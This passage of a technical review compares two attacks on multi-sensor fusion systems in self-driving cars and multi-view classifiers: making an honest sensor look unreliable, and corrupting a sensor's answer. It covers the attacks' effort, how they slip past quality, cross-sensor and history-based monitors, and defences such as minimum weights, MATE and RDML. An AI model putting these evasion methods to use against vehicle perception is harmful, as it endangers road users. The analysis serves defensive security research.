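One remedy is to put the figures on a common scale. Zhang and colleagues tried calibrating each stream's uncertainty on held-out data and, separately, normalising the amount of evidence. They compared both with their own router, a network that receives all the streams and sets the weights. The router beat the best rule based on each stream's own uncertainty by an average of 0.91 percentage points across six datasets. They also prove that, under certain assumptions about the loss, no rule that uses only each stream's own score can match the ideal weights when those weights depend on how the streams relate to each other.

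However, the router's weights are less precise on individual inputs. Across four datasets, its average weight for each component network correlated strongly with that network's overall accuracy (0.776), but its weight on a particular input had a correlation of only 0.179 with whether the network was right on that input. The router seems to have learned mainly which networks are usually better, so its weights may be a poor guide to whether a network is right during an attack.

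Zhang and colleagues also tested weaker streams by multiplying each stream's features by a random factor between 0.05 and 0.99, in two draws. On LandUse, one of their classification datasets, a method called FUML scored 45.40% and 42.14%, compared with 76.62% in the main experiments. Trusted Multi-View Classification scored 52.78% and 56.90%, compared with 60.95%, and the router scored 63.97% and 65.16%, compared with 80.48%. On another dataset, Caltech-6V, Trusted Multi-View Classification lost no accuracy. This crude change was enough to lower accuracy on some data, but Zhang and colleagues do not report the weights for these tests, so part of the loss may come from networks that gave wrong answers to weaker inputs.

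### Crude and crafted degradation

These measurements weaken the assumption that an attacker can suppress a stream just by making its data worse. More noise may have no effect on the weight, or may raise it. The ECG's weight fell under moderate noise but rose again under heavier noise, so an attacker who added more noise to lower it further would have raised it instead. The attacker needs to know which score the system uses, or to watch how the fused output responds.

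An attacker can instead design the change against the uncertainty score itself, as Galil and El-Yaniv and Obadinma and colleagues did for single models. With crude noise, the stream may have stopped giving the right answer by the time its weight falls, as the laboratory values must have done at the strongest setting. Milder damage to those values cut the effective precision by 20% when a quarter of each value was random, and by 55% when 60% was. Palo and colleagues report only the fused model's accuracy under damage, so it is unknown whether the stream's own prediction was still correct at those levels.

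None of these studies blocked part of a real sensor's view, so the effects of occlusion in the table below are inferred from how each score works.

| Reliability score | Would plain occlusion probably lower the weight? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Quality measured from the signal, such as blur or lack of structure | Yes | The score needs no judgement from the classifier, and a covered area has little structure |
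| A gate trained on bad weather or artificial damage | Yes, if the occlusion resembles the training damage | The gate has learned to lower the weight for such inputs |
| Drift measured over many inputs | Yes, if the occlusion lasts | A brief change barely affects the collection |
| Distance from the training features | Uncertain | A large occlusion may look unfamiliar, but a network can also map it to ordinary features |
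| Total evidence for the classes | Uncertain | Covering the object removes evidence, but the network may respond to the covering itself |
| Disagreement between networks or dropout runs | Uncertain | They may all make the same mistake |
| Softmax confidence or entropy | Not reliably | The classifier may stay confident, whether it is right or wrong |
| A weight learned only from the main task | Unpredictable | Damage raised the weight in some of the clinical tests |

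Occlusion alone is most likely to lower a sensor's weight when its uncertainty score measures the signal directly or was trained on similar damage. Designers often prefer such scores because they detect dirt and bad weather well, but this also makes them easy to trigger on purpose.

A single quality score for the whole camera is the most exposed design, since a smear at the edge of the image could lower the camera's weight for an obstacle in the clear centre. *RAF* and *CRUISE* reduce this exposure by estimating reliability for separate regions. If their estimates are accurate, covering one region lowers the camera's weight mainly there, where it really has lost data.

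## Does suppression take less effort than corrupting the sensor's answer?

Crude noise or an obstruction often fails to lower a stream's weight, so an attacker may have to design a change to the input that targets the uncertainty score. Those who think suppression takes less effort argue that this change can be smaller than one that makes the stream's answer wrong. Researchers have measured this mainly on single classifiers, in studies published between 2020 and 2024. Those measurements don't cover all of the attacker's work in a fused system, because suppression achieves nothing unless the remaining stream is wrong.

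### How small the change can be

An ordinary attack fails unless it pushes the input across the decision boundary. Galil and El-Yaniv argue that a confidence attack has no such threshold, because every step towards the boundary lowers the model's confidence a little.

For each image, their program calculates how the confidence score responds to each pixel value. It then moves every value up or down by the same amount ε, in whichever direction lowers the confidence. If the model already misclassified the image, the program raises the confidence instead. If the step changes the predicted label, the program halves ε and tries again, up to 15 times. If no step works, it returns the original image.

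Galil and El-Yaniv measured the damage with the risk-coverage curve. If a user accepts only the model's most confident answers, coverage is the share accepted and risk is the error rate among them. The area under the curve is the average risk over all levels of coverage, and they report it multiplied by 1,000. A confidence score that ranked answers at random would have the same risk at every coverage, so its area before that scaling would equal the model's overall error rate.

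The main test used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and a budget of 0.005 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. ResNet50, a standard image network, began with an area of 69.9, which means an average error of 7.0%. The attack raised the area to 436.9, an average error of 43.7%, while accuracy stayed at 76.01%. The effective budget was only about 0.0034 because the program shrank any step that changed a label.

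The attacker in this test did not know the target network's weights. The program computed its changes on ten other networks and queried the target only for its labels. However, all ten were ResNet50 networks, like the target, and the attack did much less damage to targets of other designs.

| Target network | Effective budget | Area before | Area after | Area for a random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
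| ResNet50 | 0.0034 | 69.9 | 436.9 | 240 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 0.0045 | 69.1 | 185.1 | 223 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.0043 | 89.7 | 236.9 | 282 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.0043 | 66.8 | 209.8 | 229 |
| VGG16 | 0.0043 | 80.5 | 207.8 | 265 |

On the other four networks, the confidence score became poor but remained better than a random ranking. The ResNet50 figure therefore applies to an attacker who knows which design the target uses. A test on a group of five ResNet50 networks supports this. The area rose from 63.8 to 279.1 when the attacker worked with ResNet50s, but only to 182.1 when the attacker worked with other designs.

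Only part of this damage is suppression, because the attack also raises confidence in wrong answers. The area under the curve depends only on how the answers rank against each other, so it cannot separate the two effects. The program also needs the true labels. There was no second stream, so the results do not show how far a fusion weight would have fallen.

### A rough comparison with changing the label

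Galil and El-Yaniv did not run an ordinary label-changing attack, but their effective budgets allow a rough comparison if those budgets are averages over all the images. In a second test, the attacker knew the target network completely. With a budget of 0.005, the average step on ResNet50 was 0.0022, or 45% of the budget. The program takes the full step whenever that leaves the label unchanged, so this can have happened on at most 45% of the images. The full step must therefore have changed the label on at least 55% of them.

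So an attacker who wanted wrong answers could have changed the label on most images with a single step of 0.005, just over one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The network already had some of those images wrong, but they made up less than a quarter of the total.

Suppression has a clearer advantage at a tenth of that budget. By the same reasoning, a full step of 0.0005 changed the label on between 16% and 31% of the images. Yet the area under the curve rose from 69.9 to 269, slightly worse than a random ranking. Very small changes can therefore ruin the confidence score while leaving most labels alone. But a change of 0.0005 is about an eighth of a brightness step, and saving the image in an ordinary file would erase it, so the advantage would be hard to use in practice.

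### Making familiar inputs look unfamiliar

Chen and colleagues attacked detectors that reject unfamiliar images, changing each pixel value by at most one brightness step (1/255) over ten rounds of adjustment. They pushed familiar images towards rejection and unfamiliar ones towards acceptance. They measured the detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a familiar image as more familiar than an unfamiliar one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

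On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, a detector that used the top softmax probability fell from 91.61% to 10.34%, and one that used the Mahalanobis distance fell from 88.53% to 32.54%. The same attacks did less harm on a set of traffic signs, where the softmax detector fell from 98.45% to 73.27% and the Mahalanobis detector from 98.29% to 70.45%. The researchers altered familiar and unfamiliar images together, so these figures do not show how much of the damage came from making familiar images look strange.

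*Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues, 2020) separates the two attacks. It tests four networks that output a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each possible set of class probabilities is. The distribution is narrow when the network has a lot of evidence and wide when it has little. The evidential networks in Trusted Multi-View Classification belong to this family, so the results are relevant to fusion by Dempster's rule, although Kopetzki and colleagues measured the distribution's spread instead of the uncertainty mass that the rule uses.

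The attack was limited by the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. A length of 0.5 was enough to severely impair the detection of unfamiliar images. On a measure that combines precision and recall, one network, PostNet, fell from 81.8 to 22.4 out of 100 when the attack made familiar images look unfamiliar. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of length 0.5 spread evenly over a small colour image is about two brightness steps per value.

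Kopetzki and colleagues also ran ordinary label attacks of the same sizes as the uncertainty attacks. A separate score measured how well PostNet's certainty picked out its correct answers. At a length of 0.5, the label attack cut that score from 98.7 to 7.8. A score that low is possible only if at most about 15% of the answers were still right. The label attack also worked well at the size where the uncertainty attack did.

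Neither group required the label to stay the same, so some of the altered images probably corrupted the sensor's answer directly. Their results are therefore an upper estimate of what suppression alone can do at these budgets.

### Raising confidence can do more damage than lowering it

Suppression lowers a system's confidence in a correct stream, but an attacker could instead raise its confidence in an incorrect one. If that does more damage for the same amount of change, suppression is the less efficient attack.

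*Perturb-and-Compare Approach for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples in Constrained Access Environments* (Lee, Byun and colleagues, 2024) tested both on CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them with text. The study treated some classes in a dataset as familiar and the rest as unfamiliar, and used the entropy of CLIP's output to tell them apart. The table shows its results beside those of Kopetzki and colleagues at a length of 0.5. The two studies used different measures, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

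| Test | No attack | Familiar images made to look unfamiliar | Unfamiliar images made to look familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of CLIP's output, CIFAR-10 | 89.88 | 47.42 | 13.77 |
| Entropy of CLIP's output, CIFAR-100 | 79.87 | 36.86 | 14.38 |
| PostNet | 81.8 | 22.4 | 23.3 |
| PriorNet | 54.4 | 17.9 | 19.5 |
| DDNet | 82.8 | 28.9 | 20.8 |
| EvNet | 80.3 | 21.7 | 34.6 |

With CLIP, lowering confidence in familiar images left the detector no better than chance on CIFAR-10, while raising confidence in unfamiliar ones made it rank them above familiar images about 86% of the time. The gap persisted with Lee and colleagues' own detection method, which blends the input with another image and compares the effect with what blending does to a known example. Used alone, that method scored 61.00 when they altered familiar images and 40.28 when they altered unfamiliar ones.

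The Dirichlet networks do not show the same pattern. Raising and lowering confidence did about equal harm to PostNet and PriorNet, but raising it did more harm to DDNet and lowering it did more harm to EvNet. The asymmetry may therefore depend on the score. One possible reason is that an attacker can bring entropy close to zero by making any one class dominate, but has to spread probability across many classes to bring it close to its maximum.

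In 2024, Ledda and colleagues attacked adversarially trained models to make them either overconfident or underconfident, using the same budget for both attacks. They measured the average gap between a model's accuracy and its confidence. Across the eight ImageNet models, the overconfidence attack moved this gap by 0.20 on average and the underconfidence attack moved it by 0.11. Across 14 CIFAR-10 models, leaving out one whose results they consider unreliable, the shifts were almost equal, at 0.11 and 0.09. The underconfidence figures may be too low, because that attack can change predicted labels, and a drop in accuracy would hide some of the drop in confidence.

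In a fused system, the asymmetry matters most when the attacker has to corrupt the remaining stream anyway. The same change can make that stream's answer wrong and its confidence high, so the attacker doesn't need to touch the honest sensor. In the distance example, shrinking the faulty sensor's standard deviation can shift the weights exactly as much as enlarging the honest sensor's. Suppression keeps an advantage over this plan only if the attacker cannot alter the remaining stream or cannot control how confident it looks.

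### What adversarial training does to the price

Galil and El-Yaniv concluded that standard adversarial training gave no significant protection against their attack, which seems at first to contradict Ledda and colleagues' conclusion that it does protect uncertainty estimates.

Galil and El-Yaniv tested only one adversarially trained network, a version of EfficientNetB0. Against an attacker with full knowledge and a budget of 0.005, it did slightly worse than the ordinary version, with an area of 569.9 against 553.3. At a budget of 0.0005, however, its area was only 144.7, against 291.5 for the ordinary version. Adversarial training made suppression harder, but only enough to matter at the smallest budgets.

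Ledda and colleagues tested 23 models from a public ranking of networks that withstand label attacks. Their attacker had a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet and took 150 steps per image. For each model, they report the average gap between the highest and lowest entropy the attacker could reach. If the entropies use natural logarithms, dividing that gap by the maximum possible entropy gives its effect on the entropy-based fusion weight that Holk and colleagues use.

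On that calculation, the attacker could move the weight by an average of 0.15 to 0.40 on CIFAR-10, again leaving out the unreliable model, and by 0.20 to 0.33 on ImageNet. These figures are the distances between the two extremes. A suppression attacker can only lower the weight from its normal value, so the change would be smaller. The effect also varied between images. In several of the CIFAR-10 models, the attack left some images with an entropy near 0.1 (a weight of about 0.96) and pushed others to around 1.6 (a weight of about 0.3).

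The ranking also lists the same models' accuracy under the strongest known label attacks at those budgets, which allows a comparison with direct corruption. Label attacks changed between 24% and 43% of the CIFAR-10 models' correct answers and between 25% and 53% of the ImageNet models' correct answers. On the remaining images, an attacker at that budget cannot make the stream wrong but may still lower its weight. In terms of perturbation size, the best case for suppression is a well-trained stream that resists direct corruption on most inputs but can still lose part of its weight.

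A designer can also train against the uncertainty attack. Chen and colleagues trained a detector on attacked images, both familiar and unfamiliar. Under their attack, its AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 98.34% to 91.26%, while the AUROC of a similar detector trained without attacked images fell from 98.54% to 25.13%.

Kopetzki and colleagues found that training PostNet with random noise made suppression harder but slightly weakened its guard against unfamiliar inputs. They used randomised smoothing, which takes a model's verdict over many noisy copies of an input and calculates how large a change would be needed to alter it. Before the noise training, this method could certify PostNet's verdicts for 99.3% of unfamiliar images but only 23.6% of familiar ones. Afterwards, the figures were 93.4% and 63.3%. Other training methods often made a model robust on one kind of image and fragile on the other.

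### Adding the cost of a wrong remaining stream

An example with two streams and two classes shows how the effort adds up in a fused system. Each stream's support for the right class is measured by its log-odds, the logarithm of the right class's probability divided by the wrong class's. The honest stream has log-odds of 3, which means it gives the right class a probability of 0.95. The other stream has log-odds of 2 or −2, which means it gives a probability of 0.88 to either the right class or the wrong one. The system multiplies the streams' probabilities, which adds their log-odds, and chooses the right class if the sum is positive. Entropy weights would lead to the same choice, as they always do with two streams and two classes.

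Assume one unit of effort moves either stream's log-odds by one. The table shows the effort that brings the sum to zero, so the attacker needs slightly more than that.

| Plan | Effort on the honest stream | Effort on the remaining stream | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining stream already wrong: suppress the honest stream from 3 to 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both streams right: corrupt the honest stream, from 3 to −2 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
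| Both streams right: corrupt the remaining stream, from 2 to −3 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Both streams right: suppress the honest stream from 3 to 1 and corrupt the remaining stream from 2 to −1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

In the first row, suppression takes one fifth of the effort of direct corruption only because something else has already made the remaining stream wrong. When the attacker also has to make that stream wrong, the total effort is the same as for a single direct corruption.

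The equality no longer holds if the attacker can change each sensor only by a limited amount. With a limit of 4 units per stream, neither single-stream plan works, but the combined plan does. The equality also fails if one stream is easier to move than the other, in which case the attacker should change the easier one as much as possible.

Suppression can take less effort when the attacker can lower a stream's weight without changing its log-odds, for example by triggering a signal-quality check. Suppose the honest stream has log-odds of 3 and the other stream has log-odds of 2. If the honest stream's weight falls to zero, the attacker only has to move the other stream from 2 to just below 0, a change of about 2 units instead of 5. Suppression therefore takes less effort overall if triggering the check takes less than the 3 units it removes. That difference equals the honest stream's log-odds,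 so it is larger when the honest stream is more confident.

The same answer holds in the distance example if both sensors start out correct at 20 m. An attacker can reach a fused distance of 36 m by moving the camera's reading to 40 m. Moving the second sensor's reading to 40 m has the same result only if the attacker also quadruples the camera's standard deviation. This extra step is worthwhile only if the second sensor's reading is much easier to move than the camera's.

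### Waiting for the other sensor to fail

An attacker can avoid the second corruption by waiting until the remaining stream is wrong on its own. If that stream is wrong a fraction q of the time and the attacker cannot tell when, the attack takes 1/q attempts on average. With the effort values in the table, suppression at random moments takes less effort than direct corruption only if q is above one fifth.

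In the cooking videos discussed earlier, suppressing the frames would succeed on at least a quarter of the clips that the full model got right, so an attacker who chose clips blindly would need at most four attempts per success on average. Corrupting the frames directly worked every time. Blind suppression would succeed far less often on the KITTI driving scenes, where the streams overlap more.

An attacker who suppresses a stream needs only one attempt if they can tell when the remaining stream is wrong. Corrupting a stream directly requires less information because most models are usually right, so changing the stream's current answer is usually enough.

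An attacker who corrupts the sensor's answer directly may also have to wait. Shen and colleagues' attack on satellite positioning, for example, could take over the fused estimate only at unpredictable moments.

### Knowledge, precision and access

Perturbation size is a poor measure of effort outside a computer. The studies of confidence attacks changed pixel values directly in stored images. An attacker who can reach a system only through its sensors cannot change every pixel by a small, chosen amount, whether to make the sensor look uncertain or to corrupt its answer. Either attack then depends on whether coarse interference is enough.

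Coarse interference, where it works at all, probably favours suppression, because making a sensor's data worse takes less control than making it show a particular false object at a particular distance. But suppression has this advantage only if the interference lowers the stream's weight before it ruins the stream's answer.

There is little evidence on how much effort it takes to physically attack fused systems, since few of the studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed examined the fusion layer. The comparison below is therefore partly an inference from how the attacks work.

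| | Suppression, remaining stream already wrong | Suppression plus corruption of the remaining stream | Direct corruption of one stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The reliability score, and when the other stream is wrong | The reliability score and the other stream's model | The stream's model, or a similar one |
| Precision | Low for a signal-quality check, high for entropy or distance | As on the left, plus a controlled false answer | A controlled false answer |
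| Timing | Limited to the other stream's failures | The attacker's choice, but both changes must coincide | The attacker's choice |
| Access | The honest sensor only | Both sensors, or a channel that affects both | One sensor, usually the most influential |

Recent evidence on large models also suggests that direct corruption is more effective. When Hussain and colleagues tested VideoLLaMA2, distorting the audio encoding flipped almost five times as many answers as drawing attention away from the video, which was the closest their tests came to suppression.

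### When each attack is the cheaper one

Direct corruption takes less effort than suppression when the remaining stream is usually right and the attacker can alter the dominant stream precisely. The attacker doesn't have to cause a second fault or wait for one, and the attack works against both fixed and adaptive weights. Direct corruption takes more effort when training has made the stream's answer hard to change, or when the corrupted stream looks unreliable, because adaptive weighting then reduces its effect.

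Suppression takes less effort when the remaining stream has a lasting fault, such as an outdated map, because the attacker can learn in advance where the fault is and needs to reach only the honest sensor. A signal-quality check reduces the effort further. Suppression may also be the only option when the attacker's budget is too small to change the honest stream's label but large enough to lower that stream's weight until the fused decision changes.

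The combined attack is the most demanding of the three, and an attacker would rarely choose it over corrupting one stream unless limits on each sensor, such as a strict plausibility check, rule that out. In the distance example, the attacker needs a reading of 100 m from the second sensor if the camera is left alone, but only 40 m if the camera is suppressed. If the system rejects any reading beyond 60 m, the attacker has to suppress the camera for the attack to work.

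## Is suppression harder to detect, and what can a system do when it notices?

A fused system can run other monitors besides a limit on plausible readings. Suppression escapes some monitors and sets off others, because it works by making a sensor look bad. There is little evidence on how visible different attacks are. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) analysed 121 papers in *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* but discussed stealth only occasionally. Their scale for the intensity of an error gives unobservable errors the same bottom grade as errors that look like ordinary faults. The difference matters for suppression, because an engineer may see the degradation clearly and still not know what caused it.

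### What each monitor registers

The simplest monitor tracks how often a model is right. Galil and El-Yaniv describe a lender that approves loans only when its model is confident that the applicant will repay. The lender monitors the model's accuracy and pays a service to screen out manipulated inputs. An ordinary attack causes wrong predictions, so the lender notices accuracy falling, but an attack on confidence leaves every prediction unchanged and so does not affect accuracy. Galil and El-Yaniv also expect the screening service to find the confidence attack harder to spot because it makes smaller changes to the inputs, though they do not base this on measured detection rates.

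The same holds for a suppressed camera, whose own answers stay correct. The fused answers get worse, so a monitor on the final output can detect the attack, but only once someone learns the true answer, which is usually after the car has acted. Investigators could then use a log of each stream's answer and weight to see that the camera was right, the other sensor was wrong, and the system followed the wrong one.

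Suppression almost by definition raises the score that a quality or anomaly monitor tracks, but the monitor can still miss an attack if its alarm threshold is too high. In the distance example, the car stops braking once the camera's standard deviation exceeds 2 m, so a monitor that raises an alarm at 3 m would miss an attack that raises the standard deviation only to 2.5 m.

An alarm gives little information about what caused it. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, sort sensor faults by origin into hardware, environmental, calibration, software and combined faults. Their software simulates 94 fault symptoms, 41 of them in cameras, 27 in LiDAR and 26 in radar. An attacker could degrade the data in many of the same ways. Possenti and colleagues add that fusion methods which give degraded data less weight can hide a fault without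 identifying the faulty sensor or the mechanism.

Comparing signal quality with the classifier's confidence may narrow down why a sensor looks uncertain. Dirt on a lens lowers signal quality and often confidence too. A small change designed to attack the classifier lowers its confidence while the image still looks sharp. However, an unusual but genuine scene can also produce low confidence on a sharp image, and crude interference affects both scores the same way dirt does.

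Suppression does harm only when the remaining stream is wrong, so in the harmful cases the streams normally disagree and a cross-sensor check can detect it. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* points out that the disagreement does not always show which sensor is at fault. Suppression makes this worse because the suppressed camera looks like the one most likely to be at fault. The size of the alarm also depends on how the check measures disagreement. In the distance example, the raw gap stays at 20 m throughout the attack, but a gap divided by the stated uncertainties shrinks as the camera looks less certain.

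*Structure-Aware Prototype Guided Trusted Multi-View Classification* (2025) makes a related criticism, arguing that methods that remove conflict by searching for the outlier often fail when the conflict comes from an adversary. A reliable third sensor can break the tie. Possenti and colleagues describe an earlier diagnostic system that treats the radar as a fault-free reference for finding faults in the camera and the LiDAR. This approach works only if the radar is in fact fault-free.

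Cross-sensor checks also fail if the attacker makes the sensors agree. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) inserted matching false objects into real camera and LiDAR recordings from KITTI, and the detector accepted them in 85.5% of 400 scenes.

### Checking against earlier frames

A system's recent history can help identify which sensor is wrong. The 2026 camera-radar study suggests predicting the current scene from earlier fused scenes and the car's own movement, then measuring how far each sensor differs from the prediction. The researchers treat this as an optional addition for cases where disagreement alone is ambiguous, and they have not evaluated it.

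Suppose the camera and the second sensor both put an obstacle at 21 m in the previous frame, and the car is moving towards it at 1 m per frame, so the predicted distance for the current frame is 20 m. If the camera now reads 20 m with a large stated uncertainty and the second sensor reads 40 m, the camera matches the prediction and the second sensor misses it by 20 m. The check correctly flags the second sensor, regardless of the camera's stated uncertainty.

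If the system ignores the check's result, the result can reverse one frame later. With the camera's weight at 0.2, the fused distance is 36 m, so the next prediction is 35 m. The camera now reads 19 m, 16 m from the prediction, and the second sensor reads 39 m, 4 m from it. The check then flags the honest camera because the prediction includes the second sensor's error. The take-over effect that Shen and colleagues found in satellite positioning is a severe version of this.

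The check therefore works best when the second sensor's error appears suddenly and the system acts at once. A designer could also base a separate prediction on each sensor's own history, which would keep the second sensor's error out of the camera's record. But if the second sensor had been wrong all along, each sensor would still match its own history, and the system could not tell from these records which one was wrong.

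| Monitor | Suppression | Direct corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the targeted stream | No change | Falls, once the true answers are known |
| Quality or uncertainty score | Fires if the change crosses the alarm threshold | May stay quiet, or show more confidence than before |
| Cross-sensor check | Fires when the remaining stream is wrong, with the honest stream as the likely suspect | Fires when the other streams are right |
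| Earlier frames | Points to the remaining stream if its error is sudden | Points to the corrupted stream if its error is sudden |

Direct corruption leaves a wrong answer that investigators can trace to one stream, but the uncertainty score may not reveal it. *Reliable Disentanglement Multi-view Learning Against View Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) found this with ECML, an evidential method built for conflicting streams. On PIE, a set of face images, an attack on one randomly chosen stream cut ECML's accuracy from 93.68% to 41.62%. ECML's estimated uncertainty should have risen, but it fell below its level on unaltered data.

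Suppression is usually easier to detect than direct corruption while it is happening, at least for a system that monitors its own uncertainty scores. It is harder to attribute, because the alarm flags the honest sensor and high uncertainty has many causes other than an attack.

### How many alarms would be attacks

The rarer attacks are, the less likely an alarm is to indicate one. Suppose, for illustration, that natural degradation from dirt, glare, fog or faults affects 1 drive in 1,000, an attack affects 1 in 1,000,000, and both always trigger the alarm. On average, a million drives would produce 1,000 alarms from natural degradation and 1 from an attack. Only about 0.1% of alarms would indicate an attack, even though the monitor detects every attack.

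When attacks are rare, even an accurate second test can flag mostly natural degradation. Suppose that in a million drives, 1 is attacked and 1,000 have natural degradation. A test that recognises every attack but mistakes 1% of natural degradation for one would flag 11 drives, of which 1, or about 9%, would be an attack. For a flagged drive to be more likely an attack than not, the test would have to misjudge fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases of natural degradation.

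These results depend on the invented rates. A vehicle that someone has a reason to target faces a higher rate of attack, and a fleet can pool its alarms. If camera uncertainty rises in twenty cars at the same junction on a dry, overcast day, dirt on all twenty lenses is an unlikely explanation. But low sun at a bend would also produce alarms in one place, so investigators would also need to know the time and weather.

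Direct corruption has a similar base-rate problem, since models make mistakes on their own far more often than attackers cause them. But those mistakes are worth fixing whatever the cause, so engineers investigate them. After a suppression attack, an engineer who inspects the camera may find that it gave the right answer and that its confidence score has returned to normal.

### Disagreement can lower trust in the honest source

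A system that repeatedly receives data from the same sources can learn which ones to trust. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) applies this idea to a smart city, where vehicles and roadside posts detect objects with LiDAR and send lists of them to a central computer. MATE estimates how far to trust each source, called an agent, and each object on the combined list.

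MATE represents trust, which lies between 0 and 1, with two numbers, α and β, that act like counts of good and bad observations. The average trust is α/(α + β). When an agent reports an object on the combined list, the object gains trust in proportion to the agent's trust, and the agent receives a score equal to the object's trust. When an agent should have seen an object but didn't report it, the object loses trust and the agent receives a score of 1 minus the object's trust. The system then scales each agent's influence on an object's estimated position by that agent's trust.

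Because these scores depend on each other, a wrongly distrusted object could make a trusted agent appear distrusted, as Hallyburton and Pajic acknowledge. Suppose an honest agent with α = 8 and β = 2, and so a trust of 0.8, reports a real object that two other agents have missed. If the object's trust has dropped to 0.2, the honest agent receives a score of 0.2 for reporting it, while the agents that missed it receive 0.8.

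MATE can also count bad evidence more heavily than good, so that trust is lost faster than it is gained. If the system is fully confident in the score of 0.2, it adds 0.2 to α and 0.8 to β, and trust in the honest agent falls to 8.2/11, or about 0.75. If bad evidence counts five times as much, β rises by 4 and trust falls to 8.2/14.2, or about 0.58. Ignoring the estimator's gradual drift, the agent would need about 16 perfect scores to regain a trust of 0.8, compared with 3 under equal weighting. A camera dazzled for a moment would lose the same amount of trust.

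Hallyburton and Pajic tested MATE in a driving simulator with four agents at an intersection. When an attacker inserted stationary false objects into one agent's data, MATE removed 94% of the extra tracking error that the attack caused. When two of the four agents reported moving false objects, the average reduction was 76%. In a third case, one agent stopped reporting two real objects. The combined object list was barely affected because the other agents still saw them, but MATE quickly lowered its trust estimate for that agent.

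None of these three cases degraded an honest sensor, but the third comes close. A suppressed sensor whose detections fall below a confidence threshold would also stop reporting real objects, and MATE would probably distrust it in the same way. However, each agent estimates what it can see by tracing its LiDAR rays, and MATE does not penalise it for missing objects outside that area. A visible obstruction might therefore reduce the agent's coverage without reducing MATE's trust in it, whereas a change that lowers confidence but leaves the estimated view intact would reduce both.

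The method also needs several sources with overlapping views. Hallyburton and Pajic note that a single agent cannot determine whether an object is real, and that attackers who control several agents can reinforce the same false object. With only two streams, as in many of the examples so far, the estimator can detect from their disagreement that something is wrong, but it has to decide which stream to believe based on how much it trusted each one beforehand.

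### Moving weight, or keeping a minimum

Systems usually respond to a doubtful sensor by giving the others more weight. After a genuine fault, this reduces performance only slightly if the remaining sensors are good, and the earlier tests of leaving out a stream found losses of only 3 to 10 points. But if an attacker has made an honest sensor look uncertain, shifting weight away from it does what the attacker intended.

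A designer could limit that harm by setting a minimum weight for each sensor. The table uses the earlier distance example, where the obstacle is at 20 m and the car brakes if the fused distance is below 30 m. In the suppression column, the camera reads 20 m and the second sensor reads 40 m. In the fault column, a damaged camera reads 40 m and the second sensor reads 20 m. The camera's stated standard deviation is 4 m in both columns.

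| Rule | Suppression: camera right | Genuine fault: camera wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive weight, camera at 0.2 | 36 m | 24 m |
| Camera's weight never below 0.5 | 30 m | 30 m |
| Camera's weight fixed at 0.8 | 24 m | 36 m |
| Use the nearer of the two readings | 20 m | 20 m |

The minimum weight reduces the error by 6 m in the attack and increases it by 6 m in the fault. Raising it slightly above 0.5 would make the car brake during the attack but not during the fault, the reverse of what the adaptive rule does. At the rates in the illustration, there could be up to 1,000 such faults for every attack. The real number would be smaller because a degraded camera is often still right, in which case a minimum weight would do no harm and might help.

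In a classification problem, if the honest stream has a minimum weight f, the other stream can flip the decision only if its margin is more than f/(1 − f) times the honest stream's. With f at 0.2, that ratio is 0.25, so a wrong stream with a modest margin could still flip the decision. With f at 0.4, it is 0.67, which protects the decision much better but also guarantees a corrupted stream at least 40% of the weight. These figures are calculations, not test results.

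### Training the estimate to resist attack

Adversarial training can make an uncertainty score harder for an attacker to change, as the results for single models showed. Wang and colleagues applied it to several streams at once and tested it on six image collections. For each example, their attack altered one randomly chosen stream over ten steps, by at most 8/255 per value, to make the model's answer wrong. This is direct corruption, so the results do not show how well the method resists suppression.

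The RDML defence first trains an evidence network on a mixture of unaltered and attacked examples. The network then scores each feature by how reliable it looks, and a mask splits the features into a clean part and a suspect part. Another network tries to repair the suspect part. Finally, an attention step gives less weight to whatever still looks unreliable, and Dempster's rule combines the streams.

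The table shows accuracy averaged over five runs for PIE, for a set of plant leaves, and for NUS-WIDE, a set of web images.

| Method | PIE, unaltered | PIE, attacked | Leaves, unaltered | Leaves, attacked | NUS-WIDE, unaltered | NUS-WIDE, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Multi-View Classification | 91.85% | 17.79% | 86.81% | 21.00% | 35.67% | 15.42% |
| Cao and colleagues' method | 90.88% | 11.28% | 98.00% | 5.88% | 43.83% | 11.58% |
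| ECML | 93.68% | 41.62% | 94.63% | 54.40% | 41.21% | 16.83% |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 97.79% | 88.97% | 97.94% | 87.25% | 46.67% | 29.83% |

Wang and colleagues report an average lead of 6.36 points under attack over the best rival on each collection. For MSRC, one of the six collections, the rival they used scored 81.43%, although another in the same table scored 83.81%. Using the stronger rival lowers the average lead to about 6.0 points. Their method also led on five of the six unaltered collections, so the protection did not reduce accuracy there.

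Ordinary adversarial training was a much less dependable defence for the fused models. On scene images, it raised accuracy under attack from 13.51% to 42.74% for the 2022 extension of Trusted Multi-View Classification. On PIE, it cut the same model's accuracy from 40.29% to 1.47%. The five runs behind the 40.29% figure varied widely, with a standard deviation of 19 points.

The gains came mostly from cleaning the features, with very little from reweighting them. Removing the attention step lowered accuracy under attack on PIE only from 88.97% to 87.79%, while removing the split into clean and suspect features lowered it to 5.44%. A designer could therefore leave out the attention step and keep most of the benefit, without giving an attacker a new weight to manipulate.

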